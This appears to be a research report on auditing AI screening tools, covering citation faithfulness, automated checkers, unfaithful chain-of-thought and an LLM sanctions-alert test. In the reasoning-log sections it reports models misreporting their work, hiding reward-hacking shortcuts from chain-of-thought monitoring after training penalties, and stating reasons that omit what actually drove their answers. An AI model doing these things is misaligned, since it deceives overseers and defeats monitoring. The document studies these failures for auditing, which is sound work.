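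*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues at the accountancy firm PwC, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether the page supported the facts in the sentence. All the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages at least 80% of the time. Their pages supported the facts less often, from 38.9% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reviewer who clicks on a citation and sees the right topic has therefore learned little about whether the page supports the sentence.

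Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls the agents could make when searching. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the facts fell from 78.6% to 16.7% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80.0% to 57.9%. The researchers suspect that the models confuse facts from different sources when combining many of them. Part of the decline may come from the method, because their program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A page can therefore be marked as not supporting a sentence that came from somewhere else, and this probably happens more often in long reports.

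Hirsch and colleagues could locate such errors because they had complete logs from three open-source systems, each of which passes information through a chain of model agents. Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. For every faulty sentence, they traced the fault back through the chain to the agent that introduced it. They distinguished claims with no basis in that agent's input from claims that had a basis there but either lost all or part of their citation or came from uncited notes.

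In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the agent that assembles the report. Most of these were citation errors, and about three in ten were invented content. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal number of another agent's notes, which no reader could look up. In all three systems, agents that summarised one document at a time did best, with errors in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. An AI-Q agent that summarised all of a search's results together made errors in 62.0% of sentences.

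This suggests that the Luxembourg agent's thirty justifications for individual pages are probably more trustworthy than its final summary, which is the part a busy analyst reads. Hirsch and colleagues also tried the remedy that Ou and Lapata had used for long summaries. On a larger set of 50 questions, giving AI-Q's final agent extracts from the sources instead of other agents' notes raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The recall figures have standard errors of about 4 points, so the gain in recall is less certain than it looks.

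The kind of error matters as well as the number. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examined papers written by AI research agents and found that 47 of 53 unsupported figures were real values from the wrong place, such as another experiment or measure. The equivalent in Keller's file would be "convicted in 2021". A program that only searches the documents for the date would accept it, because the year appears in D2.

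The newest models still overstate what their sources contain. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied specific research questions. The 40 questions came from newly accepted conference papers. In 43 cases, the models described a cited paper as answering all or nearly all of a question, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. The questions were about academic novelty, but a similar mistake matters in screening, where a tool may treat an article about someone similar to the customer as an article about the customer.

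### How well automatic checkers work

Most of these audits use software to check whether a page supports a claim, because people cannot read tens of thousands of claim-page pairs. One common type of checker is an entailment model, a fairly small model trained to classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The other is a large language model used as a judge, which receives the claim, the page and written instructions, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. A judge can follow a complicated rule such as "a charge is not a conviction", but its verdicts depend on the wording of the prompt.

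Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers. The share of unsupported citations ranged from about 3% to about 18% depending on the checker. They also tested the checkers on 208 pairs of scientific claims and passages that people had labelled:

| Checker | Supported claims it accepted | Unsupported claims it caught |
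|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 90% | 54% |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 46% | 92% |
| DeBERTa-NLI, an entailment model | 25% | 97% |

AttrScore accepted nearly half of the unsupported claims, while DeBERTa rejected three-quarters of the supported ones. The checkers differ mainly in how strict they are. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the cut-offs so that all three caught the same share of unsupported claims, the checkers performed about equally well. At their usual settings, however, another checker accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that any one of them flagged. A vendor's statement that "97% of our citations are supported" therefore means little unless the vendor also names the checker and reports its error rates on human-labelled claims.

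The same problem helps explain why two studies of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, reached very different figures. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected answers to trending searches in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 single facts. The cited pages conflicted with 4.1% of these facts, and the text the researchers could retrieve did not address another 7.0%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google that September and estimated that only 56.7% of the cited statements were supported. Health questions may be harder, but the second study also graded much longer statements, averaging about 40 words, and one unsupported detail can make a whole statement count as unsupported.

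Agnoli and colleagues tested their checker, an open-source model called HallOumi, against human coders on 100 statements. The model and the coders agreed on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the coders found support where HallOumi had not. The raw results were therefore too harsh, and the 56.7% figure is corrected for this. Other studies report similar accuracy. Hirsch and colleagues' checker gave exactly the same label as people for 76% of 50 sentences, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between their judge and human raters. With error rates like these, auditors can use a checker to estimate how a tool performs across thousands of files, but they can treat its verdict on a single sentence about Keller only as a reason to look at the cited page.

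Auditors can avoid a common source of false alarms by giving the checker the whole cited page. Some programs give it only the beginning to save money, and Goo and colleagues found that this makes the share of unsupported citations look several times larger than it is. A court judgment usually states its outcome at the end, so a checker that reads only the first few thousand characters might reject a correct report of an acquittal.

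Newer checkers have done better in some tests. Zyskind's models recognised most of their own exaggerations when asked separately how fully each paper answered the question and given the full text where available. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. In *ScientistCrew* (2026), researchers deliberately pointed some citations at the wrong paper. An AI citation auditor caught all of these in each of three runs and raised no false alarms about the unaltered citations. A second check by a current model is cheap and clearly worthwhile. But planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones, and Goo and colleagues show that this can matter a lot.

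Their method sets a checker's cut-off so that it catches a chosen share of the bad citations. An auditor collects *n* citations that people have judged unsupported, and the checker scores each from 0 to 1 for how likely the page is to support the claim. To catch a share 1 − *α* of such errors, the auditor ranks the scores from lowest to highest and places the cut-off at position

*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

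With 99 known errors and a target of 90%, *k* is 90, so a person reviews every citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest score among the known errors. If a new error is of the same kind as the known ones, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off.

The kind of error used to set the cut-off is crucial. Goo and colleagues first set it using easy errors, in which the cited passage came from the right paper but did not answer the question. The checker then caught only 37% of harder errors from another dataset, where the passage was closely related to the claim but did not support it. A bank that uses this method should therefore collect errors from its own files, such as charges reported as convictions and articles about other people with the same name. Pairing random pages with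 random sentences would make the checker seem more reliable than it is.

### Supported sentences about the wrong person

A perfect checker would still accept "Prosecutors charged Marta Keller with fraud in 2019 [D1]", because D1 reports that about somebody called Marta Keller. That this person is the bank's customer is a separate claim, which a justification usually leaves unstated. Splitting the text into separate claims can hide the problem. A program may change "The customer was charged with fraud" to "Marta Keller was charged with fraud" so that the claim makes sense on its own, and the checker then finds the same name in D1.

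*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) demonstrates this with 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by several people (4.6 on average). Language models wrote biographies in which each fact was true of someone with that name, but no single person matched the whole biography. A checker that takes one fact at a time and accepts any page with the right name would mark every fact in such a biography as supported.

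Organisations can also share a name, sometimes deliberately. Acelas and colleagues tested ten model configurations on a fabricated customer from "PathoSense Labs", with the web address pathosense.org. A real Belgian biotechnology company uses pathosense.com. Eight of the ten configurations accepted the false institution, and most of those eight did so by citing accurate information about the real company. Their justifications could therefore have passed a check of source fidelity even though the customer was fake.

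A screening tool can fix this by stating the identity match as a separate claim, such as "The customer is the Marta Keller in D1, because both have the same date of birth [D1][customer file]." A checker can then look for the date of birth in both D1 and the customer file. In Keller's case, the checker would find no proof and label the claim "absent", so the reviewer would know that the charge may concern somebody else.

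The cited article may also be false. If D1 misreported the case, every sentence that repeated the error would still have source support, and D4 would appear to confirm the error. Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely independent of the share of supported claims. Agnoli and colleagues found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate it was by physicians' standards. A rule on source quality, like the one in the DNA study, would exclude the blog but not a mistaken report in a reputable newspaper.

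AI-generated pages make this harder. *RAG Collapse* (2026) ran an AI-text detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited and classified 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Detectors make mistakes, and a generated page may be accurate. But if several such pages are based on one false report about Keller, a screening tool can cite them all correctly, and a reviewer who opens every link will find the same accusation each time. To find the error, the reviewer has to trace the story to its origin and compare it with the court record.

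## Whether models use the sources they cite and the reasons they state

A citation can pass every check in the previous section and still be post-rationalised, in which case it is no guide to why Keller's score is 0.72. Wallat and colleagues wrote their definition of a faithful citation with this possibility in mind. Suppose a tool has retrieved a set of documents *A*, and its answer contains a statement *s* that cites a document *a*. The citation is faithful if

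- *a* belongs to *A*, so the tool really did retrieve it;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

An auditor does better to record support and causation separately, since a misread page and an unused page need different repairs.

It is hard to test whether a cited document caused a model's statement, but Wallat and colleagues derive two consequences that an outsider can check. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or else draw it from another source, such as a different document or its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant material to the context, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

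Some products write the answer first and then search for pages to attach to it, which Wallat and colleagues call unfaithful by design. A bank can identify these products without an experiment by asking its vendor whether the model writes the citations together with the text or a separate step adds them afterwards.

### Planting a phrase in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested the consequence about irrelevant material in 2024 on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained for RAG. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries with answers in Wikipedia, and the model received five short passages for each. The test had four steps:

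1. The model answers the question and attaches citations to short statements, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The researchers copy one of these statements and append it to a document that the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for that statement.

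If an unrelated article ends with the words "Emperor penguin" and a model cites it as a source on the world's tallest penguin, the model is probably matching words. When researchers planted text like this in a random document, Command R+ cited that document in 12% of cases (116 of 936). It cited 57% of the time when the text was planted in a document it had judged relevant but never cited, and 55% of the time when it had already cited the document for something else.

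These percentages cover only the answers in which the old statement reappeared, which were 63% to 70% of all answers. In the random variant, 116 citations would be 8.6% of all 1,344 questions.

Wallat and colleagues summarised the results as "up to 57%" of citations being post-rationalised. That figure is the share of doctored documents that one model cited when answering Wikipedia questions, in the worst of three variants, but *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies it to current RAG systems in general. The documents were doctored by appending the model's own words, which nobody does in ordinary use. Command R+ could also cite several documents for one statement, so in some cases it may have added the doctored document to a good citation.

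### The same test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told it to end every sentence with exactly one citation, so a sentence could cite a planted document only in place of another. They took the four consecutive words with the most characters in each sentence and appended them to another passage. They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the old one and checked its citation.

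In one case, the model was asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it answered Heath Ledger, citing a passage from an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which had mentioned neither the actor nor the film. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

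Their main improvement was a control. A raw rate shows how often the model cites a doctored passage, but the model might have cited some of those passages anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate for the same context without the planted words:

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control needs no extra run. Deleting the four words restores the original context exactly, and the model, on settings that always select the likeliest next token, then reproduces its original answer. That answer did not cite the passage, so the control rate is zero. For passages already cited elsewhere in the answer, the control depends on what the researchers count, as the results for Natural Questions show:

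| Where the words went | What counted | Words planted | Control | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage the answer did not cite | Citation on the matching sentence | 14.0% | 0% | 14.0 points |
| A passage from another question | Citation on the matching sentence | 10.8% | 0% | 10.8 points |
| A passage cited for another sentence | Citation anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |
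| A passage cited for another sentence | Citation on the matching sentence | 13.0% | 0% | 13.0 points |

Across the four datasets, the model cited the passage containing the planted words somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. These raw rates are not evidence of bad citation, because Khan and Bhuyan selected passages that the model already cited. The control rate was therefore 100%, and the rate was lower with the planted words. Suppose a tool cites D3 for Keller's birth year, and an experimenter adds "charged with fraud in" to the end of D3. The next answer will probably cite D3 again for the birth year, and anyone who counts every citation of D3 will wrongly attribute that citation to the planted words.

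This probably does not invalidate the original 55%, even though that figure comes from the same kind of passage. Wallat and colleagues write that they checked for citations of the selected statements, and when citations were counted that way in the repeat, the control was close to zero. The size of their figure also suggests that they counted this way. If they had counted citations anywhere, 55% would mean that 45% of the documents lost all their citations after gaining words that matched the answer, whereas only 10% to 21% did so in the repeat. But they published no control run, and their filter for answers that repeat the old statement does not replace one. Khan and Bhuyan found that the four words returned in 60% to 74% of answers with nothing planted at all. The 55% may therefore reflect a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

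Rates were lower in the repeat. For retrieved passages that the model had not cited, the attributable rate was 14.0% on Natural Questions, 9.1% on QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, and 14.8% on HAGRID. Across these three datasets, which all use Wikipedia, there were 145 moved citations out of 1,123, or about one in eight. On RAGTruth, which uses other web pages, the rate was only 2.9%. The RAGTruth answers were also longer, so Khan and Bhuyan cannot explain the difference. Adverse media also consists of web pages, but results for court reporting may differ again, so a bank would have to run the test on its own files.

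Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning. The training rewards an agent when its final answer matches a reference answer. None of the three cited more faithfully than the original model, and the experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a change of seven percentage points. The only clear difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth. They gave every agent the same five passages and did not let it search, so they could have missed a benefit that appears only when an agent chooses its own sources.

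The likely reason is that the reward doesn't depend on which passage the agent cites. A vendor that trains a screening model to reproduce analysts' past decisions creates the same problem. The model may become better at clearing and escalating alerts, but nothing in the training teaches it to cite the page it used. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to the training and penalizing each citation that follows the planted words.

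### Word matching or an answer from memory

A moved citation doesn't prove that the answer came from memory. The model may have read Ledger's name in the passage about him, answered from it, and then mislabelled its source by citing whichever passage best matched its sentence. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model citing the cartoon summary could be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are now in that summary. They haven't checked by hand how often this more charitable reading fits. It seems strained for Ledger, because the planted words are an unfinished sentence and another passage states the fact in full.

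In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the citation mechanism inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it the same question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar form. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of opening a citation rather than ending the sentence. The signals that mattered early on marked whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The signal at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most influential.

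Van Dort and Heuss could also adjust citation largely separately from the answer. When they amplified the components involved in citation by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of its missing citations, with almost no effect on whether its answers were correct. When they weakened the components, it dropped 9 of 13 unjustified citations with a small loss of accuracy. They conclude that citing may run in parallel to answering. However, they did not trace how the model produces its answers, so the two processes may overlap more than these results suggest, and they tested only one small model on single-fact questions. Still, the findings support the word-matching explanation. If a screening tool cites by matching words, it could cite the wrong page, because every page in the file contains the customer's name.

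So the objection is largely right about what planting can prove. But the citation still fails as a record, because a reviewer who opens the cartoon summary learns nothing about where the answer came from.

To detect answers from memory, a researcher has to change the facts. *Cited but Unused* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces the value a model asserted, in every passage that contains it, with a different one. A model that still gives the old value cannot have taken it from the passages. In the four tested models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, between 89% and 100% of such answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as answers taken from the passages:

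| Model | Answers from memory with a citation | Answers from the passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 of 38 | 392 of 417 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 35 | 373 of 390 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50 of 56 | 209 of 224 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66 of 70 | 362 of 371 |

By these counts, answers from memory made up between 8% and 20% of the two groups combined. The models were capable of citing properly, since 86% to nearly 100% of their citations for answers from the passages pointed to a passage with the right value. But they failed to leave the citation off when they had not used a passage.

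In this experiment, checking whether the cited passage supports the answer would catch every answer from memory, because the passage was changed to contain a different value. In an ordinary file, the passage and the model's memory usually agree, so an answer from memory would usually pass the same check. The share of answers from memory could also be higher in ordinary files, because the passages don't contradict the model's memory.

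Memory also limits the removal test. *The Deterministic Horizon* expresses the test as a score for a document *d* and a claim *c*:

effect of *d* on *c* = P(*c* | *d* present) − P(*c* | *d* removed)

If the tool reports a fraud charge in 19 of 20 runs on Keller's full file and in 18 of 20 without D1 and D4, the measured effect of the two documents is 0.95 − 0.90, or 0.05. The documents may have mattered more than this suggests, because Zyskind found that a source can keep its influence after it is removed. When he replaced a relevant paper with another, the share of hedged answers fell by 47 percentage points if the model did not remember the paper and by only 14 if it did. An auditor who removes a famous news story and sees no change has shown that the model did not need that page, but the score may still depend on the model's memory of the story.

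### Reasoning logs as an audit trail

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A tool can store this text, which is longer than the short justification and often contains doubts and discarded ideas that never reach the reviewer. The model generates the chain of thought too, so it needs the same test as any other explanation before it can serve as the audit trail that the short justification fails to provide.

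Researchers usually test whether a model states its real reasons by using hints. They ask the model a question with and without a hint that favours one answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models gave plausible reasons for answers that a bias had produced. In one of their tasks, the model had to choose between two people in an ambiguous situation. The researchers added weak evidence that could count against either person, so the model could cite that evidence instead of a stereotype.

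Those models wrote out their reasoning only because the prompt asked for it. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) reports tests of models trained to reason at length, including the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that their written reasoning didn't always disclose what they had used to reach an answer. An auditor can run the same experiment on a screening tool by adding an analyst's note, "this one looks bad to me", to Keller's file and running the file again. If the score rises and the log doesn't mention the note, the log is an incomplete record of the decision.

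More recent work suggests that a log can be incomplete without any scheme to deceive. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, looked at models that misreport the work they have done. The reasoning often reveals no plan to mislead, and a typical line before the false report is "Let me summarize what I've done." Because searching the log for bad intentions will often turn up nothing, a reviewer has to compare the report with the record of the model's actions.

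### Measuring which reasons count

A hint test covers only the cue that the researcher thought of. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, a study from MIT and Microsoft, developed a more general measure. A helper model lists the concepts in a question, such as the age, sex and skills of two job applicants. It then rewrites the question many times, changing or removing one concept and leaving the rest alone. For each concept the researchers calculate two numbers:

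- The *causal effect* is how much the model's answers change when the concept changes. They measure it as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answer probabilities, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same and grows as they move apart.
- The *explanation-implied effect* is how often the model's explanations give the concept as a reason.

The faithfulness score is the correlation between these numbers across all concepts. It approaches 1 if the explanations mostly mention the concepts that matter and is negative if they mostly mention the ones that don't.

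In their introductory example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. With the sexes swapped and everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations frequently cited age, traits and skills but never sex. The stated reasons also varied. One explanation cited the younger woman's problem-solving as a strength, and another, after the swap, cited the older woman's experience.

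The same thing happened with medical evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to recommend long-term treatment for a 19-year-old with signs of an eating disorder, who had collapsed at cheerleading practice:

| Concept | Causal effect | Share of explanations that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

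The explanations never mentioned the most influential concept, so a doctor could check every fact in them and still miss that concept.

Across 30 medical questions, the faithfulness scores were 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 30 questions about social bias, they were 0.75, 0.56 and 0.62. The oldest model scored highest on both sets, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely and all three models are now old. The scores also combine different kinds of unfaithfulness. GPT-4o more often concealed the effect of its safety training. In one question about a rich man and a poor man, it declined to say which was incompetent and explained that the evidence was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently picked one of the men on the same evidence.

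A screening tool could hide a reason in the same way. It might refer a customer for manual review "because the reports are inconclusive" when the referral was actually triggered by the mention of a religion or a political party. The reports might well be inconclusive, and an auditor could discover that the tool normally decides such cases itself only by rerunning the case without the sensitive detail.

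For Keller, an auditor would vary the charge, the acquittal, the birth year and the name one at a time, and compare the change in score with how often the justifications mention each. MIT CSAIL's *When AIs explain themselves, how can we tell if they’re lying?* notes that this method can underestimate the influence of concepts closely correlated with others. The fraud charge appears in both D1 and D4, so the auditor has to change it in both. The result for one file is also very uncertain: even with 50 answers per question, the score for the patient above was −0.27, with a 90% interval from −0.75 to 0.22. The method is better suited to finding patterns across a batch, such as nationality affecting scores in many files whose justifications never mention it.

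### What happens when training penalises the log

A bank that finds embarrassing reasons in its logs may want the vendor to train them away, which can make matters worse, according to evidence Google published in October 2026. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), issued alongside a post on the same model by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, analyses a small training run that was not part of any production model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts, or ways to earn a good grade without doing the task properly, had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

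Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures showing that terms related to such cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during the run. Anyone monitoring the log would have thought the problem was disappearing. But features of the solutions that tend to accompany cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run after Google had removed the visibility of the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

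This was a single small run on tasks with shortcuts to exploit, and screening may differ, but a similar problem could arise there. Suppose reviewers mark down every justification that mentions a customer's nationality, and the vendor trains the model on their marks. The model would get the same marks whether it stopped using nationality or only stopped mentioning it. To reward the model only for not using nationality, the vendor has to change the nationality in test files and check that the score stays the same.

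Google's starting figure is also a reason to keep the logs, since nearly nine in ten of the model's shortcuts appeared in its chain of thought before the penalty took effect. A log that contains a bad reason is valuable evidence against a decision, and reading logs to find cases for closer testing takes little effort. The absence of bad reasons is weaker evidence in a decision's favour, particularly if the vendor cannot rule out that its training penalised what the logs contained. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling its chain of thought. The better a model can control that text, the less an auditor can infer from what is missing.

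### Well-known people

None of these experiments tested whether a screening tool judges people from memory, so what follows is an inference. Language models learn a lot in training about politicians, executives and the subjects of major scandals. When a model screens one of these people, it may associate the name with bribery before it reads any pages. It could then give a high score on that basis and cite whichever retrieved page fits. The results in *Cited but Unused* suggest that the model would cite the page whether or not it had used it.

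The danger is greatest when the model's memory is out of date. A model may have learned about a minister's indictment from thousands of articles, but the acquittal came after its training ended and appears in one retrieved notice. Memory can also favour the customer, if a celebrated founder's reputation outweighs a recent fraud report in the file. Memory is less of a risk for an unknown customer such as Keller, but she could share a name with somebody notorious.

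A model's correct memory is useful because it may point to a conviction that the search missed. Wallat and colleagues argue that a model that answers from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. In screening, the tool could write "possible conviction, no document found" in the justification and start another search. Otherwise the bank holds an accusation that neither its staff nor the customer can trace to a source.

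The same doubt applies to the Luxembourg agent's test results, because a model told to score only stated facts can still use what it learned in training. The high scores for people on the US sanctions list may be partly due to models recognising famous names, and the experiment could not separate this effect from that of reading the pages.

Renaming the subject would separate them better. An auditor could proceed as follows:

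1. Choose files on well-known people and, for comparison, files on obscure people with similar allegations against them. Store the retrieved pages and switch off live search.
2. In a copy of each file, replace the person's name with an invented one wherever it occurs, including in headlines, web addresses and the customer record. Change the names of relatives, companies and places that would give the person away, and leave the reported conduct, dates and outcomes alone.
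3. Run the original and the renamed file many times each with the same model and settings, using several invented names from the same language as the original.
4. Calculate how far the average score falls after renaming for the well-known people, and subtract the fall for the obscure ones.

Like Khan and Bhuyan's control, the comparison with obscure people helps separate the effects of memory from any other effects of renaming. *MemoReason* (2026) reports tests of nine models on questions about documents with real names and versions with fictitious ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the names, all nine models did significantly worse on the fictitious versions. When the answers stayed the same, only three did. A model that reads a renamed file less well could give it a different score without having remembered anything.

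Suppose a group of ministers averages 0.80 under their own names and 0.55 under invented ones, while the obscure group falls from 0.40 to 0.37. The ministers' average falls by 0.22 more than the obscure group's (0.25 − 0.03), so 0.22 of their score came from their names, although the justifications attributed all of it to the cited pages.

If the score changes when the person is renamed, the cause might still be something the name suggests, such as nationality or social class, rather than a memory of the person. The auditor can check this by keeping the real name and changing a fact, as *Cited but Unused* does. For example, the auditor can edit a test copy of the sources so that every page reporting a minister's conviction reports an acquittal instead. If the tool still writes "convicted" and cites one of those pages, the word came from the model's training. An unchanged score after renaming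 is less conclusive, since a model may recognise a famous affair from the sums and dates alone.

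## Sanctions alerts where the reason and the decision disagree

A sanctions alert is a simpler case than Keller's file. The tool compares one customer record with one list entry, and the bank's written policy determines which differences are enough to clear the customer. A program can therefore check whether a decision follows from its stated reasons. Huyut (2026) ran this check on three language models in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* One of the models often described an alert correctly and then made the wrong decision.

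Huyut, who works at a Turkish bank, tested open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers. The models did the job of a first-level analyst, who discounts an alert or escalates it to a second-level investigator.

### The policy and the customers

The policy is 291 words long. It tells the analyst to escalate an alert unless there is clear evidence that the customer is not the listed person. Either of two findings counts as clear evidence:

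- **Date:** the customer's date of birth conflicts with every date on the list entry. A minor discrepancy is not a conflict. Examples are a swapped day and month, a year that is off by one when the day and month agree, and one wrong digit in the day.
- **Name:** the customer's name is different from every name and alias on the entry. Variant spellings, transliterations, changes of word order and missing parts still count as the same name.

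A difference in nationality is not enough on its own.

For each alert, the model received the policy, the customer's details and the full list entry. It returned a name assessment ("same", "variant" or "different"), a date assessment ("match", "minor discrepancy" or "conflict"), a decision and a written reason. The two assessments determine the correct decision, because the policy requires escalation unless the name is "different" or the date is a "conflict".

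Huyut took 7,103 entries from the UK and EU sanctions lists and generated 12,200 synthetic customers. Of these, 1,200 were listed people, most of them under altered names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Half of the listed people had a date of birth that matched the list, and half had one that differed slightly. The 11,000 unlisted customers included namesakes born at least five years apart from the listed person, and people with the same date of birth as a listed person but a different, similar-looking family name.

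Fuzzy matching, which scores how alike two strings are, raised 5,823 alerts and found 1,117 of the 1,200 listed people. A second search with embeddings brought the total to 7,383. Huyut also ran simple rules on the same alerts for comparison. The most useful rule discounts an alert if the dates conflict under the policy and escalates every other alert that fuzzy matching raised.

### Fewer false alarms

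These are the results for the alerts from fuzzy matching, as Huyut had planned to calculate them:

| Method | Listed people missed | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0% | 135.5 |
| Date rule | 1.8% | 24.4 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 16.9 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 7.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 0.6 |

The date rule escalated 298 innocent customers because it cannot clear someone who has the same date of birth as a listed person and a similar name. The models could judge whether the names were really different, and DeepSeek escalated 206, Qwen 86 and Gemma 7. Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, found a similar advantage with the names and addresses of organisations. On average, their language models produced 92% fewer false positives than the best fuzzy method and detected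 11% more true matches. A model can work out that "Havin Bank Ltd" is Havin Bank Limited and "Haven Banking Co." probably isn't, while a fuzzy score rates both as similar.

The models assessed dates correctly in 98.3% to 98.5% of alerts, so each made more than 100 mistakes over 7,383 alerts. A short program can make the same comparison without error. Many of the comparisons were also easy, since the namesakes' dates were at least five years off.

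### How the safety test passed by mistake

Huyut registered a safety test before running the models on the study data. A model would pass if its miss rate, after allowing for statistical uncertainty, was less than two percentage points above the date rule's. All three passed. But the date rule missed 1.8% of the listed people. It should have missed none, because Huyut had not intended to give any listed person a conflicting date.

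The fault was in the program that generated the customers. It created some minor discrepancies by changing one digit of the day of birth. If this produced day 0 or a day above 28, the program used the 18th instead. For someone born on the 31st, that changes both digits, which the policy treats as a conflict. The error affected 21 listed people, 20 of whom had raised an alert. The date rule correctly discounted all 20, but the test counted them as misses.

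Excluding these customers, the rule missed none of the listed people and the models missed 1.6% to 2.2%. The true difference could be as large as 2.5 to 3.2 percentage points, depending on the model, so none of the models passed.

The models had seemed safe because they escalated people whom the policy told them to discount. Huyut's counts imply that they did this in 59 of 60 cases (20 people, each screened by three models). In a real bank this might have been a lucky mistake, since the customers were listed people. But it means the models did not apply the date clause as written, and DeepSeek also made the opposite mistake of treating minor discrepancies as conflicts.

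Huyut found the fault by tracing every case missed by a rule that should have missed none, and published both results. Two affected customers had already appeared in the pilot and raised the rule's miss rate from zero to 1.8%, but Huyut did not investigate them at the time.

### Three ways to clear the same person

Suppose a sanctions list includes an invented Abd al-Rahman K., born on 4 May 1970, and a bank has a customer called Abdurrahman K., born on 4 May 1971. The policy requires escalation. A model can wrongly clear this customer in several ways:

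| Name assessment | Date assessment | Decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant | Minor discrepancy | Escalate | Correct |
| Variant | Conflict | Discount | The date assessment is wrong |
| Different | Minor discrepancy | Discount | The name assessment is wrong |
| Variant | Minor discrepancy | Discount | The decision contradicts correct assessments |

All three mistakes occurred in Huyut's test, and each model had its own characteristic one. Without the affected customers, 1,097 listed people had raised an alert:

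| Model | Listed people missed | Called the date a conflict | Called the name different | Contradicted its own assessments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 21 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash Next | 24 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 6 | 11 | 0 |

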